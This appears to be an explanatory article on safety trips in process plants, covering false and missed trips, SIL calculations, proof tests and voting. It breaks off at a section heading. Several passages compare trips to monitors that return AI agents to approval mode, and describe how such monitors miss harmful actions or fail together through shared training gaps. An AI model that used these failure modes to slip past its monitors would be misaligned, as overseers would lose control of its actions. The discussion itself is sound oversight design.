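# Safety trips and false shutdowns in process plants, and what they teach about withdrawing autonomy from AI agents

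## What is a safety trip, and in what two ways can it go wrong?

A safety trip is an automatic action that stops an industrial process, or part of one, when a measurement crosses a danger limit. Chemical plants, refineries and offshore oil platforms rely on many of them. A safety instrumented system (SIS) carries out the trip. It consists of sensors, logic and valves or switches, separate from the plant's ordinary controls, that bring the process to a safe state, in which the hazard is absent or tolerable. Each protective action the system performs is called a safety instrumented function (SIF). For example, one function might close a furnace's fuel valve when too little liquid flows through the furnace. One SIS usually runs many functions on the same logic.

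A trip can fail to happen when there is real danger, or happen when there is none. Engineers have to consider both errors together, because reducing one often increases the other. For example, a low-flow limit set close to the normal flow catches trouble early but also stops the plant for harmless dips.

Most disturbances never reach the SIS. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains that the ordinary control system absorbs many kinds of upset, but some are too large or sudden for it, and some begin with a failure of the control system itself. An alarm may give an operator the chance to step in before the SIS acts. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which predates the current standards, puts the typical chance that an operator fails to take the correct action at one in ten, even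 in a well designed system, and at one in a hundred at best. For many hazards, operators would fail too often or respond too slowly.

### One trip from start to finish

A refinery furnace, or fired heater, burns gas to heat a liquid that runs through tubes inside the firebox. The moving liquid carries away heat that would otherwise destroy the tubes. *Estimating Fired Heater Coils Safety Time using Transient Analysis* (Ahamad, Thakur and colleagues, 2017) notes that flow can suddenly be lost if the pump feeding the furnace stops or someone accidentally closes a valve in the inlet line. If this happens, the burners keep firing and the tube walls get hotter. Engineers call the time from the start of such an upset until the process becomes unsafe the process safety time. Ahamad and colleagues estimate it by simulating how the wall temperature rises minute by minute, because the usual furnace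 calculations assume steady conditions and can't capture this change.

The trip has to finish within that time. A flow sensor that serves only the SIS sends its reading to the logic solver, a dedicated controller that compares the reading with a fixed trip limit. An alarm normally sounds earlier, at a milder limit. If the flow stays below the trip limit for longer than a short delay, the logic solver switches off an electrical signal. In a common arrangement, that signal powers a small solenoid valve that supplies compressed air to the main fuel valve. Without the signal, the air escapes, a spring pushes the fuel valve shut and the burners go out. HSE advises that a trip should not reset itself unless there is a good justification, so a person normally has to restart the furnace.

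The short delay is a compromise between the two errors. In *What conditions are tied to fired-heater shutdown interlocks?*, a panel discussion published by AFPM, the American refiners' trade association, Richard Todd of Norton Engineering explains that delays keep instrument noise from causing false trips but must not exceed the process safety time. The refiner Andeavor allowed one to four seconds for low fuel-gas pressure and five to ten seconds for low combustion air flow. An engineer from CITGO, another refiner, objected that nobody can react to an alarm in four seconds. Andeavor's Eric Légaré agreed, and thought the delay might just be there to let an instrument blip pass.

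A fire at a Dutch refinery in August 2017 shows what the low-flow trip is for. *A safety device can't protect you if it is bypassed!* (2025), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), reports that the flow through a furnace stopped while the burners kept firing. A tube overheated and burst, and more than 100 metric tons of flammable liquid escaped and burned. Nobody was hurt, but the company had to replace the furnace, and the unit was idle for about a year. The furnace had a low-flow trip, but it was in bypass, meaning disabled while the process kept running.

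### Why the system is separate, and why it acts when power fails

Suppose the flow meter used for ordinary control sticks at a normal reading. The controller won't respond as the real flow falls, and neither would a trip that relied on the same meter. A single fault would then both cause the danger and remove the protection. Lundteigen therefore defines independence strictly, requiring each system to have its own sensors, logic solver, and valves or switches.

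The same reasoning leads offshore platforms to divide protection among several systems. One shuts down individual process units, another handles emergencies across the whole facility, and a third detects fire and gas. If all three ran on one logic solver, a single failure could disable them together. In practice, two of these systems may close the same large shutdown valve, each through its own solenoid valve, which Lundteigen counts as only partial independence. According to HSE, supposedly separate systems may also share power supplies, wiring routes, rooms, maintenance procedures and maintenance staff. Lundteigen notes that railway signalling, where a failure of normal operation can be immediately dangerous, instead combines control and safety in one system.

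Most trips act by removing power. In the furnace, the fuel valve closes if a cable is cut, a fuse blows or compressed air is lost, just as it does on a command from the logic solver. Engineers call this fail-safe design. It is useful because such a fault stops the process and is noticed, when it might otherwise stay hidden until the trip was needed. However, it also causes more false trips. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) gives fail-safe design as one reason these systems tend to interrupt normal operation, and argues that designers should calculate how often this will happen.

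Removing power does not make every process safe. Some hazards call for a positive action, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that stops a reaction, and HSE points out that the power supply then becomes part of the safety system. A false trip can also be so costly that designers may depart from the fail-safe convention and choose a trip that needs power to act. The engineering consultancy Kenexis gives the example of a hydrocracker, a refinery unit that treats oil with hydrogen at high pressure, whose emergency action is to release that pressure. Designers who choose this kind of trip need a way to detect a dead supply or a broken circuit, because the plant will keep running after either fault.

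### The two standards

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) govern most of this work. IEC 61508 covers safety functions performed by electrical, electronic or programmable equipment in any industry, and other committees base standards for their own sectors on it. IEC 61511 is the version for the process industries, and its first part sets requirements for the specification, design, installation, operation and maintenance of an SIS (IEC, 2016). Under both standards, engineers assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands of required reliability.

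The current edition of IEC 61511 is the second, from 2016, with a 2017 amendment to its first part. The set that IEC (2026) put on sale in February contains the same texts and is not a new edition.

IEC 61508 is closer to a real change. The edition in force dates from 2010. Voting on the first part of a third edition closed on November 13, 2026, and *Standards Development*, a page from the British industry body The 61508 Association, gives an expected publication date of early 2027. The summary of changes in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) includes a clarification about artificial intelligence, which the new edition treats as a class of software technology. The clarification is modest, since the related requirements stay within the hazard and risk analysis and the text refers readers to outside guidance for the rest.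 The draft of the definitions part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds terms for the same purpose.

### Missed trips and false trips

A demand is a real hazardous condition that calls for the trip. Many safety functions face a demand less than once a year. A missed trip occurs when the function does not respond to a demand. A false trip is a trip without a demand, called a "spurious trip" in the engineering literature and often a "nuisance trip" by plant staff. If the furnace's flow sensor sticks at a normal reading and the pump then fails, the result is a missed trip. If the sensor drifts down to zero while the liquid flows normally, the result is a false trip.

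False trips are easier to detect than missed trips. Operators notice a false trip within seconds, but a fault that would cause a missed trip, such as a fuel valve that has seized open, may go unnoticed for years. A plant therefore gets far more everyday experience of false trips, even though missed trips may be much worse.

"False trip" can also be a loose term, because people use it for events of quite different size. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, separated three levels:

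- Spurious operation is the activation of a single part without a demand, as when one flow sensor wrongly signals low flow.
- A spurious trip is the activation of a whole safety function without a demand. One faulty sensor is enough to cause it if the function has only one. If the function needs two sensors out of three to agree, a single spurious operation changes nothing in the plant.
- A spurious shutdown is a partial or full stop of the process without a demand. A spurious trip is a common cause, but a fault in ordinary process equipment or a human mistake can have the same result with no trip at all.

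The distinction affects any count of false trips. Counting every malfunctioning sensor in a maintenance record will overstate the problem. Counting every unexplained stop in a production log will wrongly attribute some stops to the safety system when they were caused by pump faults or human error.

In their lecture slides *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate how often a function trips falsely by adding up three contributions for the sensors, the logic and the valves in turn.

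One cause of a false trip is a fault inside the safety system. A sensor drifts, a solenoid coil burns out or a valve closes by itself, and the faulty part behaves as if the process needed to be shut down.

The second contribution comes from what engineers call dangerous detected failures, which are faults that would have prevented a trip if the system's self-tests had not caught them in time. Designers often set the system to trip when it finds one, because they reason that a plant should not keep running without protection. Such a trip is deliberate and may well be prudent, but the process was in no danger when it stopped. Published methods differ on whether to count it, so two competent analysts can calculate different false trip rates for the same hardware. For a function with a single channel, Lundteigen and Rausand add the rate of these failures to the rate of internal faults, as does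 a technical report from the International Society of Automation. The PDS method, another of the methods they compare, leaves them out.

False demands make up the third. Here every part works as its designers intended, and what misleads the system lies outside it. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish a signal that resembles a hazard, such as reflected sunlight that a fire detector registers as flame, from a real but unintended one, such as the flame of a welder at work. The welding flame is the harder case, since a more accurate flame detector would still respond to it. Their formula for this contribution is

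false trips from false demands = (λa + λb) × (1 − PFDavg)

where λa is the rate of misleading signals such as sunlight, λb the rate of real but unintended ones such as welding, and PFDavg the average probability that the function fails when a demand arrives. The last factor is there because a broken function will not respond to sunlight either. PFDavg is normally so small that engineers drop the factor, but it makes the point that better hardware does not prevent this kind of false trip.

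IEC 61508 classes the faults that cause false trips as "safe failures". Under the 2010 definition, which Lundteigen and Rausand reproduce, a failure is safe if it makes the safety function operate spuriously and so puts or keeps the equipment in a safe state, or if it raises the probability of this. "Safe" here means that the fault tends toward shutdown, whatever losses the shutdown causes. OREDA, a collection of reliability data from the offshore industry, classes the same events as critical failures because they interrupt production. *Safe vs Dangerous*, an article from the chip maker Analog Devices, notes that the IEC 61508 definition changed between the 1998 and 2010 editions, and that a failure that counts as safe under the standard for road vehicles may not count as safe under IEC 61508.

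The classification assumes that the state after the trip is safe. That is usually true of a furnace with its fuel cut off, but not of a moving car whose airbag has just inflated, which is Lundteigen and Rausand's example of a false activation that creates a hazard. According to their slides, IEC 61511 requires designers to estimate the false trip rate and take it into account, but does not prescribe how.

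Both errors also occur in the supervision of AI agents. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task of many steps by running commands, editing files, sending messages or making purchases. It may work independently or in approval mode, in which a person must accept each consequential action before it runs. Reversion is the automatic return of an agent from independent work to approval mode. It works much like a trip, with approval mode as the safe state. A monitor checks the agent's actions against a limit, and crossing the limit ends the independent work. Like the flow sensor, the monitor measures only a sign of danger. A command that deletes ten thousand files can look the same whether the agent is clearing out temporary data, as its user asked, or destroying the only copy of a company's records. A strict limit will sometimes stop the legitimate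 action, which is a false block, and a loose one will sometimes let the harmful action through, which is a missed action. As with the welder's flame, a monitor can also detect an activity correctly when there is no danger, for example by flagging an intrusion attempt when an agent is probing a network for weaknesses at the owner's request.

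## How reliable does a trip have to be, and how is that calculated?

Engineers calculate how reliable a trip must be by dividing the accident's expected frequency without the trip by the frequency the company or its regulator will tolerate. The result is the risk reduction factor. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes a tank whose pressure would exceed the design limit once in five years, when the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years. The risk reduction factor is then 2,000. A single safety function could achieve this by failing no more than once in 2,000 demands. A function that fails once in 100 demands would also be enough if the tank has an independent safeguard that fails once in 20.

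Setting the tolerable frequency is awkward, because any figure above zero means accepting that some people may be hurt. According to Lundteigen, the offshore industry often uses once in 10,000 years for the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, and typically once in 100,000 years for each event that could cause such a loss.

### A worked example: overfilling a petrol tank

Most hazards already have several safeguards, and engineers need a consistent way to count how much each one reduces the risk. A common method is layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA), which the American Center for Chemical Process Safety and several companies, including Dow, developed in the 1990s. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) applies it to a petrol tank that ships fill about 50 times a year. The hazard is that the tank overflows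 and the vapour cloud explodes, as happened at Buncefield, a British fuel terminal, in December 2005. The example's figures are typical of studies that Chambers reviewed over 20 years, though HSE, his employer, does not endorse them for use elsewhere.

One possible cause is that operators open the wrong valves and send the petrol to a tank that is already full. Chambers puts the chance of this at 1 in 200 per transfer, which comes to 0.25 times a year. An explosion also requires calm weather, so that the vapour can collect (probability 0.03), and then ignition (0.8). Three safeguards stand in the way: a high-level alarm with an operator to respond, a separate level check by a second operator, and an existing automatic high-level trip. Each gets a failure probability of 0.1. The old trip gets no better figure because it does not conform to IEC 61511. Multiplying everything gives

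0.25 × 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000006 explosions per year

The blast could reach people outside the site, so Chambers sets the tolerable frequency at 0.0000001 per year, or once in ten million years. The frequency from this one cause is 60 times that limit.

The other four causes are a miscalculation of the free space in the tank, a ship that sends too much, a level gauge that sticks, and an inlet valve that fails to close. If the gauge sticks, the alarm doesn't count as protection, because it relies on the same gauge. Together, the five causes give about 0.000022 explosions per year, which is 219 times the tolerable frequency, so the site needs a further safety function that fails in no more than 0.00456 of demands. If engineers had analysed each cause separately and designed for the worst, they would have asked for a risk reduction factor of only 60 instead of 219. Chambers has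 seen many studies that considered only one cause.

The factor of 219 is in addition to the credit for the old trip. If the site replaced that trip instead of adding to it, the new function would have to provide a factor of about 2,190.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand writes that a layer of protection should be independent, address a specific hazardous event, be dependable, and allow regular checks that it still works. Even if the safeguards are independent, 0.00456 is approximate, because most of the inputs are round estimates. If calm weather were twice as common, the permitted failure probability would halve. Process Improvement Institute's *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), which presents the views of the method's originators, describes LOPA as only one option for judging risk.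 It considers an experienced team's qualitative judgement often excellent, and recommends LOPA mainly for keeping decisions consistent.

### The four SIL bands and how often demands arrive

Engineers translate the required probability into a safety integrity level. The tank's 0.00456 falls in the SIL 2 band.

| SIL | PFDavg, for low demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, for high or continuous demand |
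|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Some industries rule out SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and run a function that reliable. According to Lundteigen, railway signalling relies on SIL 4 because it has few other safeguards.

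The table has two measures because the meaning of a failure depends on how often demands arrive. A low-demand function faces no more than one demand a year. Its owner has time to find a fault by testing before anyone needs the function, so the useful measure is the chance that it is broken when a demand comes. NTNU's *Concepts and Requirements*, a summary of Rausand's textbook from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the frequency of hazardous events as

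hazardous events per year = PFDavg × demands per year

A high-demand function faces more than one demand a year, and a continuous one acts all the time as part of normal operation. If such a function breaks, a demand will probably expose the fault before the next test does, or the hazard will follow almost at once. The important measure is therefore how often the function breaks, so the last column counts failures per hour. For low-demand functions, HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below one.

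The simple product is also accurate only when demands are short. A fire pump has to start and then keep running. In NTNU's example, a fire breaks out once in 20 years, the pump has a 2% chance of not starting, and it breaks down at a rate of 0.01 per hour during a three-hour fire. The breakdowns add 3%, so the pump fails in 5% of fires, or once in 400 years. Using only the 2% PFDavg would give one failure in 1,000 years.

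### The calculation for a single channel

Suppose a low-demand function has one sensor, one logic solver and one valve, and that together they suffer two dangerous undetected failures per million hours, or about one every 57 years. Such a failure prevents the trip, and nobody notices it until there is a demand or a proof test, which normally checks that the function responds to a simulated danger.

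Assume that the function works perfectly just after a proof test and that the failure rate λDU is constant. The probability that the function is broken t hours later is

PFD(t) = 1 − e^(−λDU × t) ≈ λDU × t

The approximation holds while λDU × t is small. The probability therefore climbs in an almost straight line, reaches λDU × T at the end of a test interval of T hours, and drops back to zero once technicians have tested the function and repaired any fault. The average height of a straight line that starts at zero is half its final height, so

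PFDavg = λDU × T / 2

Green and Bell (2017) derive the same formula in *Proof Testing* by reasoning that a fault occurs, on average, halfway through the test interval and stays hidden until the next test. With yearly tests, T is 8,760 hours and PFDavg is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or 0.0088. Halving or doubling the interval gives the other rows below.

| Test interval | PFDavg | Risk reduction factor | SIL band |
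|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.0044 | 228 | 2 |
| 1 year | 0.0088 | 114 | 2 |
| 2 years | 0.0175 | 57 | 1 |

Being in the right SIL band is not enough for the petrol tank, which needs an average probability of failure on demand of no more than 0.00456. With yearly tests, this function is in SIL 2, but its average probability of failure is almost twice that limit. Testing every six months just meets the limit. The probability also rises between tests. With yearly tests, it reaches 0.0175 just before each test, which would be SIL 1 if it lasted.

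More frequent tests shorten the time a fault can stay hidden but, as Lundteigen points out, they do not make the equipment more reliable. The formula applies only to a single channel, because voting between several channels changes the calculation. It also leaves out any time the function spends in bypass.

### Why the parts add up, and why detected faults matter less

A single-channel trip fails if any one of its parts fails. When the probabilities are small, the chance that at least one part is broken is very nearly the sum of the separate chances:

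PFDavg of the function = PFDavg of sensor + PFDavg of logic + PFDavg of valve

Suppose the two failures per million hours consist of 0.6 for the sensor, 0.1 for the logic solver and 1.3 for the valve and its solenoid. With yearly tests, these parts contribute 0.0026, 0.0004 and 0.0057 to the trip's average probability of failing on demand. A flawless sensor would lower the total only to 0.0061, which is still too high for the tank. A better sensor may therefore help little if the valve is the weak part. For the same reason, engineers assign a SIL to the whole function, and a certificate for one component does not establish the trip's SIL.

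The calculation so far leaves out dangerous failures that the system's own diagnostics find. These matter much less, because they disable the function only until someone repairs it. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (Jahanian, Parker and colleagues, 2020) gives figures for a boiler sensor. The sensor has 250 detected failures per billion hours, each of which takes eight hours to repair, and 50 undetected dangerous ones, with a test every two years. The detected failures make the sensor unavailable for 0.000002 of the time, and the undetected ones for 0.00044. The undetected failures are five times rarer but cause about 200 times as much unavailability. Good diagnostics help by moving failures from the undetected group to the detected one, but they cause more false trips where designers have set the system to trip on detected faults.

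### What a proof test can miss

The formula assumes that a proof test finds every hidden fault, but real tests often don't. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* notes that a test would destroy some components, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions. Other components are hard to test while the plant is running, or testing them exposes workers to pressure or toxic material. Green and Bell add that technicians may not look for a blockage in the thin tube that connects a sensor to the process, or may see a valve move without checking that it closes fully.

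Faults that the routine test misses keep accumulating until a more thorough test or an overhaul. If the routine test finds a share C of the faults at interval T1, and a complete test finds the rest at interval T2, then

PFDavg = C × λDU × T1 / 2 + (1 − C) × λDU × T2 / 2

Suppose the yearly test of the function above finds 90% of faults, and the rest are found only at a complete overhaul every ten years. The faults the test finds contribute 0.0079 to the probability of failure and those it misses contribute 0.0088, for a total of 0.0166. Missing 10% of faults therefore nearly doubles the probability of failure and moves the function from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

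Making partial tests of a valve more frequent soon stops improving its reliability. HSE gives the example of a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year on a plant that shuts down every four years. If the valve is tested only at those shutdowns, its PFDavg is 0.032. Moving it part of the way every three months, without stopping the process, reveals a stuck valve or a faulty solenoid, but not a valve that fails to close completely. These partial tests reduce PFDavg to 0.015, but even hourly ones would reduce it only to 0.014. HSE's failure rates are only illustrative, but with figures like these the valve alone would limit the whole function to SIL 1.

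### A minimum of spare hardware

Different calculation methods usually give similar answers. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, applied four methods to the same set of cases and got very similar results. The inputs are a bigger worry, because a designer who picks an optimistic failure rate can make almost any design look good enough. Green and Bell show how a plant can estimate the rate from its own records: 14 dangerous failures among 750 devices over ten years come to about 0.2 per million hours. But few plants have that many identical devices in the same conditions.

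The standards therefore also set a minimum hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of dangerous faults that the sensors, the logic or the valves must be able to have and still do their job. A single sensor has a tolerance of zero. Two sensors have a tolerance of one if either can cause the trip. PTQ (2024), a refining trade magazine, lists the minimums, which are the same in IEC 61511 and one of the two routes in IEC 61508. The minimum is zero for SIL 1 and for SIL 2 in low demand, one for SIL 2 in high or continuous demand and for SIL 3, and two for SIL 4. A single device with 0.1 undetected dangerous failures per million hours and a perfect yearly test has a PFDavg of 0.00044. This falls in the SIL 3 band, but SIL 3 still requires a second device. Lundteigen compares the rule to brake pads because it limits how far engineers can rely on their calculations.

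The other route in IEC 61508 can require fewer devices when each one trips falsely more often. It sets the minimum number according to the safe failure fraction, the share of a device's failures that either lead towards a trip or are detected by diagnostics. Suppose a simple valve has, per million hours, one undetected dangerous failure and one failure that closes it without a demand. The fraction is 50%, so SIL 3 requires three such valves in series. If the valve closed falsely twice as often, the fraction would rise to 67% and two valves would be enough, although each would be no better at closing when needed. PTQ reports that designers and manufacturers have long tried to show a fraction of at least 60% to save the cost of the extra valve.

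### Failures that the number leaves out

The main criticism of PFDavg is that it covers only random hardware failures, which come from parts degrading over time. It leaves out systematic failures, which have a fixed cause in the specification, design, installation or procedures and remain until someone removes that cause. If an engineer sets a furnace's low-flow limit too low, the trip will come too late on every demand. A proof test won't reveal the mistake if it only checks that the trip acts at the limit the engineer chose.

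*Random versus Systematic Failures*, from exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, explains that the standards committee chose to count random failures and leave out systematic ones. The committee reasoned that a change to the design or procedure could fix a systematic fault permanently. IEC 61508 also states that engineers can predict the rates of random failures with reasonable accuracy, but not those of systematic failures.

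This distinction is less clear in real plants. An article in Control Global, a trade magazine, lists damage from scaffolding, lightning, dripping water, and people standing on equipment. These failures have definite causes but happen at random times, and the article argues that they may account for most of a function's actual failure rate. The Norwegian PDS method departs from the IEC standards on this point, and SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010) has a section on quantifying systematic failures.

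The standards address the criticism with requirements for how people work on the system, from hazard analysis to dismantling. Many of these requirements become stricter as the SIL rises. Lundteigen lists documentation of each development step, division of the design into small modules, and checks such as simulation or inspection. IEC 61511 also requires independent assessors to review the system before start-up and at intervals afterwards. If a component's developers meet the requirements for a given level, the component gets a matching "systematic capability", which Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?* describes as a scale from SC 1 to SC 4.

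This answer is reasonable but incomplete. A rating of SC 3 is evidence that the developers took the care expected for SIL 3, but it does not show that design errors defeat fewer than one trip in 1,000. If the hardware data are right, the true probability of a missed trip can only be higher than the calculated one, and nobody can say by how much.

A trip's reliability can depend heavily on its program, as in the boiler that Jahanian and colleagues analysed. The trip cuts off the gas when two of three sensors report a low water level, but the program first corrects all three readings for pressure, using one pressure sensor unless it detects a fault there. If that sensor reads too high and the program doesn't detect the fault, all three corrected readings can miss a low level. The probability of this is 0.00044, about 2,000 times that of any two level sensors both reading too high. Jahanian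 and colleagues found the weakness only because they traced the actual program, and they still assumed that it was otherwise correct.

Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting artificial intelligence in safety functions. She argues, among other things, that training data replace an explicit specification and that engineers cannot review a trained system as they would ordinary code. A language model that monitors an AI agent raises the same difficulty. If it misses one harmful action because of a gap in its training, it may well miss similar ones, and a failure rate per hour would not capture that.

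## How does voting between sensors trade missed trips against false ones?

A single channel with a yearly test fails in 0.0088 of demands, which exceeds the petrol tank's limit of 0.00456. (A channel can be one sensor, one valve, or a whole path from sensor to valve.) Instead of testing more often, the site could install a second channel, so that the trip still works when one has failed. But the second channel can also give false signals. The number of channels that have to agree before the trip acts determines whether the plant gets fewer missed trips, fewer false trips or fewer of both.

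### Two valves in one pipe

Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, considers a pipe with two shutdown valves, one after the other. Both are open in normal operation, and closing either one is enough to stop the flow in an emergency. A trip is therefore missed only if both valves stick open. However, the flow also stops if either valve closes without a command, so false trips are about twice as frequent as with a single valve. Engineers call this arrangement 1oo2 ("one out of two") and a single valve 1oo1.

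Suppose instead that the pipe splits into two branches, each wide enough for the full flow and each with its own valve. Both valves must now close to stop the flow, which makes the arrangement 2oo2. If one valve closes when it shouldn't, the liquid takes the other branch and the plant keeps running. But if either valve sticks open, the trip fails.

The logic solver can combine sensor signals in any way the designer likes, so voting between sensors needs no special piping. A common choice is 2oo3, in which the plant trips when any two of three sensors indicate danger. If one sensor is stuck at a normal reading, the other two can still cause a trip, and a false reading from one sensor can't cause a trip alone. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* describes 2oo3 as the most costly and complex of the four arrangements, but popular where a plant needs a high SIL and can't tolerate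 the false trips of 1oo2. It recommends a single device unless that device fails to meet the target for missed trips or the target for false ones.

### Why the two errors mirror each other

MooN voting is the general case: N channels trip the plant when at least M of them call for it. An arrangement that is MooN for tripping is always (N − M + 1)ooN for avoiding false trips. Ye's proof takes only a few steps:

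1. When there is no danger, the plant trips falsely as soon as M channels give a false signal.
2. To avoid a false trip, at most M − 1 channels may give one.
3. The remaining channels, at least N − (M − 1) = N − M + 1 of them, must therefore stay quiet.

With two-out-of-five (2oo5) voting, for example, two working sensors are enough to trip the plant in an emergency, but two false signals at the same time will also trip it.

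A trip needs M working channels, so a MooN arrangement can tolerate N − M broken channels before it misses a trip. It can also tolerate M − 1 false signals. These two numbers add up to N − 1, so each extra channel adds tolerance for one more fault, and M determines whether that fault can be a broken channel or a false signal. With three channels, 1oo3 tolerates two broken channels and no false signals, 2oo3 tolerates one of each, and 3oo3 tolerates no broken channels and two false signals. With four, 2oo4 tolerates two broken channels and one false signal.

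Specialists can get this wrong too. Ye points out that a technical report from the International Society of Automation (ISA) gives an incorrect false trip formula for 2oo4, because the formula does not account for 2oo4 becoming 3oo4 when the aim is to avoid false trips.

### Formulas for any arrangement

IEC 61511 requires a maximum false trip rate for each safety function but gives no formula for it. Ye uses the mirror rule to convert a textbook formula for missed trips into one for false trips. Both formulas include the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a channel's failures that hit all the channels at once (common cause failures).

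For missed trips, the average probability of failure on demand is

PFDavg = [N! / ((M − 1)! × (N − M + 2)!)] × ((1 − β) × λDU × T)^(N − M + 1) + β × λDU × T / 2

Here λDU and T are each channel's dangerous undetected failure rate and test interval, as before. The first term is the chance that enough channels have failed independently to prevent a trip. The second is the chance that a common cause has disabled them all. It has the same form as the single-channel formula because such a failure makes the group behave like a single channel.

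The fraction at the front comes from averaging over the test interval. In a 1oo2 arrangement, the probability that each channel has failed independently by time t after the last test is (1 − β) × λDU × t, so the probability that both have failed is the square of this. The average of t² over a test interval of length T is T²/3, which gives the fraction 1/3. For 2oo3 the fraction is 1, three times as large, because there are three different pairs of channels that can fail.

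Multiplying the two channels' average probabilities gives T²/4, which is a quarter too low, because technicians usually test both channels together, so both are most likely to be broken just before the next test. Summers reports in *Viewpoint on ISA TR84.0.02* that fault tree analysis, a common method of risk assessment, does multiply the averages, and that the difference led ISA committee members to disagree about what PFDavg means. She adds that the difference is seldom significant. The same problem arises between separate safety systems. Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020) corrects for it by multiplying the combined probability by 1.33 for two systems with the same test schedule and by 2 for three.

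For false trips, the rate is

STR = [N! / ((M − 1)! × (N − M)!)] × ((1 − β) × λSTR)^M × MDT^(M − 1) + β × λSTR

where λSTR is the rate at which one channel gives false signals and MDT is the mean down time, meaning how long a faulty channel stays out of order. Lundteigen and Rausand derive the part before the plus sign in two steps. Any of the N channels can give the initial false signal. A trip follows only if at least M − 1 of the others also give one before technicians have repaired it, and for each of the others the chance of this is about (1 − β) × λSTR × MDT.

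The formula has no common cause part when a single fault is enough to produce the error. This happens for missed trips when M = N, as in 2oo2, and for false trips when M = 1, as in 1oo2. In both cases, β is also set to zero in the rest of the formula.

The formulas differ mainly in how long after a first fault a second one can do harm. After a hidden dangerous fault, that period lasts until the next proof test. After a false signal, which normally shows up at once, it lasts only the day or so that a repair takes. Voting can therefore suppress independent false signals far more effectively than independent hidden faults.

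### A worked comparison

Suppose each channel has two dangerous undetected failures and five false signals per million hours. Technicians test the channels once a year and repair a faulty one within 24 hours, and β is 5% for both kinds of error. The formulas then give these results.

| Arrangement | PFDavg | Share from common causes | False trips per year | Share from common causes | False trips per year with 200 such functions |
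|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.0088 | – | 0.044 | – | 9 |
| 1oo2 | 0.00053 | 83% | 0.088 | – | 18 |
| 2oo2 | 0.0175 | – | 0.0022 | 99.6% | 0.4 |
| 2oo3 | 0.00072 | 61% | 0.0022 | 98.7% | 0.4 |

A function with a single channel has a false trip about once every 23 years. A plant with 200 such functions would have one about every six weeks with single channels, every three weeks with 1oo2, and every two years or so with 2oo2 or 2oo3. If false trips occur at random and at a constant rate, as Lundteigen and Rausand often assume, the plant with 2oo3 has a 64% chance of going a year without one.

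Both 1oo2 and 2oo3 easily meet the petrol tank's limit of 0.00456. The 2oo2 arrangement avoids false trips as well as 2oo3 does and needs one fewer channel, but it misses twice as many demands as a single channel. Kenexis therefore reserves it for functions with low SIL requirements. Compared with 1oo2, 2oo3 cuts false trips by a factor of about 40 but misses about a third more demands. This trade-off is usually worthwhile if the third channel is a sensor, but it may not be if the third channel is a large shutdown valve, which may cost far more and needs extra piping.

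The false trip figures for 2oo2 and 2oo3 depend on someone noticing when one channel gives a false signal. Everyone notices with a single channel or 1oo2 because the plant stops, but with 2oo3 it keeps running. Ye assumes that diagnostics or routine inspections will reveal most such faults. If these faults stayed hidden until the yearly test, the 2oo3 rate would rise from 0.0022 to about 0.0074 false trips per year. An alarm that sounds when one sensor disagrees with the others is therefore important.

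### Why a third identical sensor helps less than expected

If all failures were independent, going from 1oo2 to 1oo3 would reduce PFDavg from 0.0001 to 0.0000013, a 76-fold improvement. With β at 5%, PFDavg falls only from 0.00053 to 0.00044. Adding more identical channels can't bring it below 0.00044, because that is the probability that a common cause has disabled them all. In this model, redundancy can make either error at most 20 times (1/β) rarer than with a single channel.

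Calculations that leave out common causes can therefore greatly understate the false trip rate. Kenexis gives a rate of 4.5 per million hours for a single device and 0.0029 for 2oo2, about 1,550 times lower. These figures match the formula with β set to zero and a 72-hour repair time. With β at 5%, the 2oo2 rate would be nearly 80 times Kenexis's figure. Qi, Kan and colleagues (2020), in *Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems*, also found that common causes account for most of the false trip rate in sensors and logic solvers.

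Common causes can be ordinary. Summers mentions a blockage in a process connection that several sensors share. Others are sea spray, cold weather, sand in the fluid, or a technician who makes the same calibration mistake on three sensors in one morning. Real but unintended demands have a similar effect. If three flame detectors all respond to a welder at work, 2oo3 voting won't prevent the false trip. Voting would have the same limit with several AI monitors built on the same language model if they tend to make the same mistakes.

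### How large is the beta factor?

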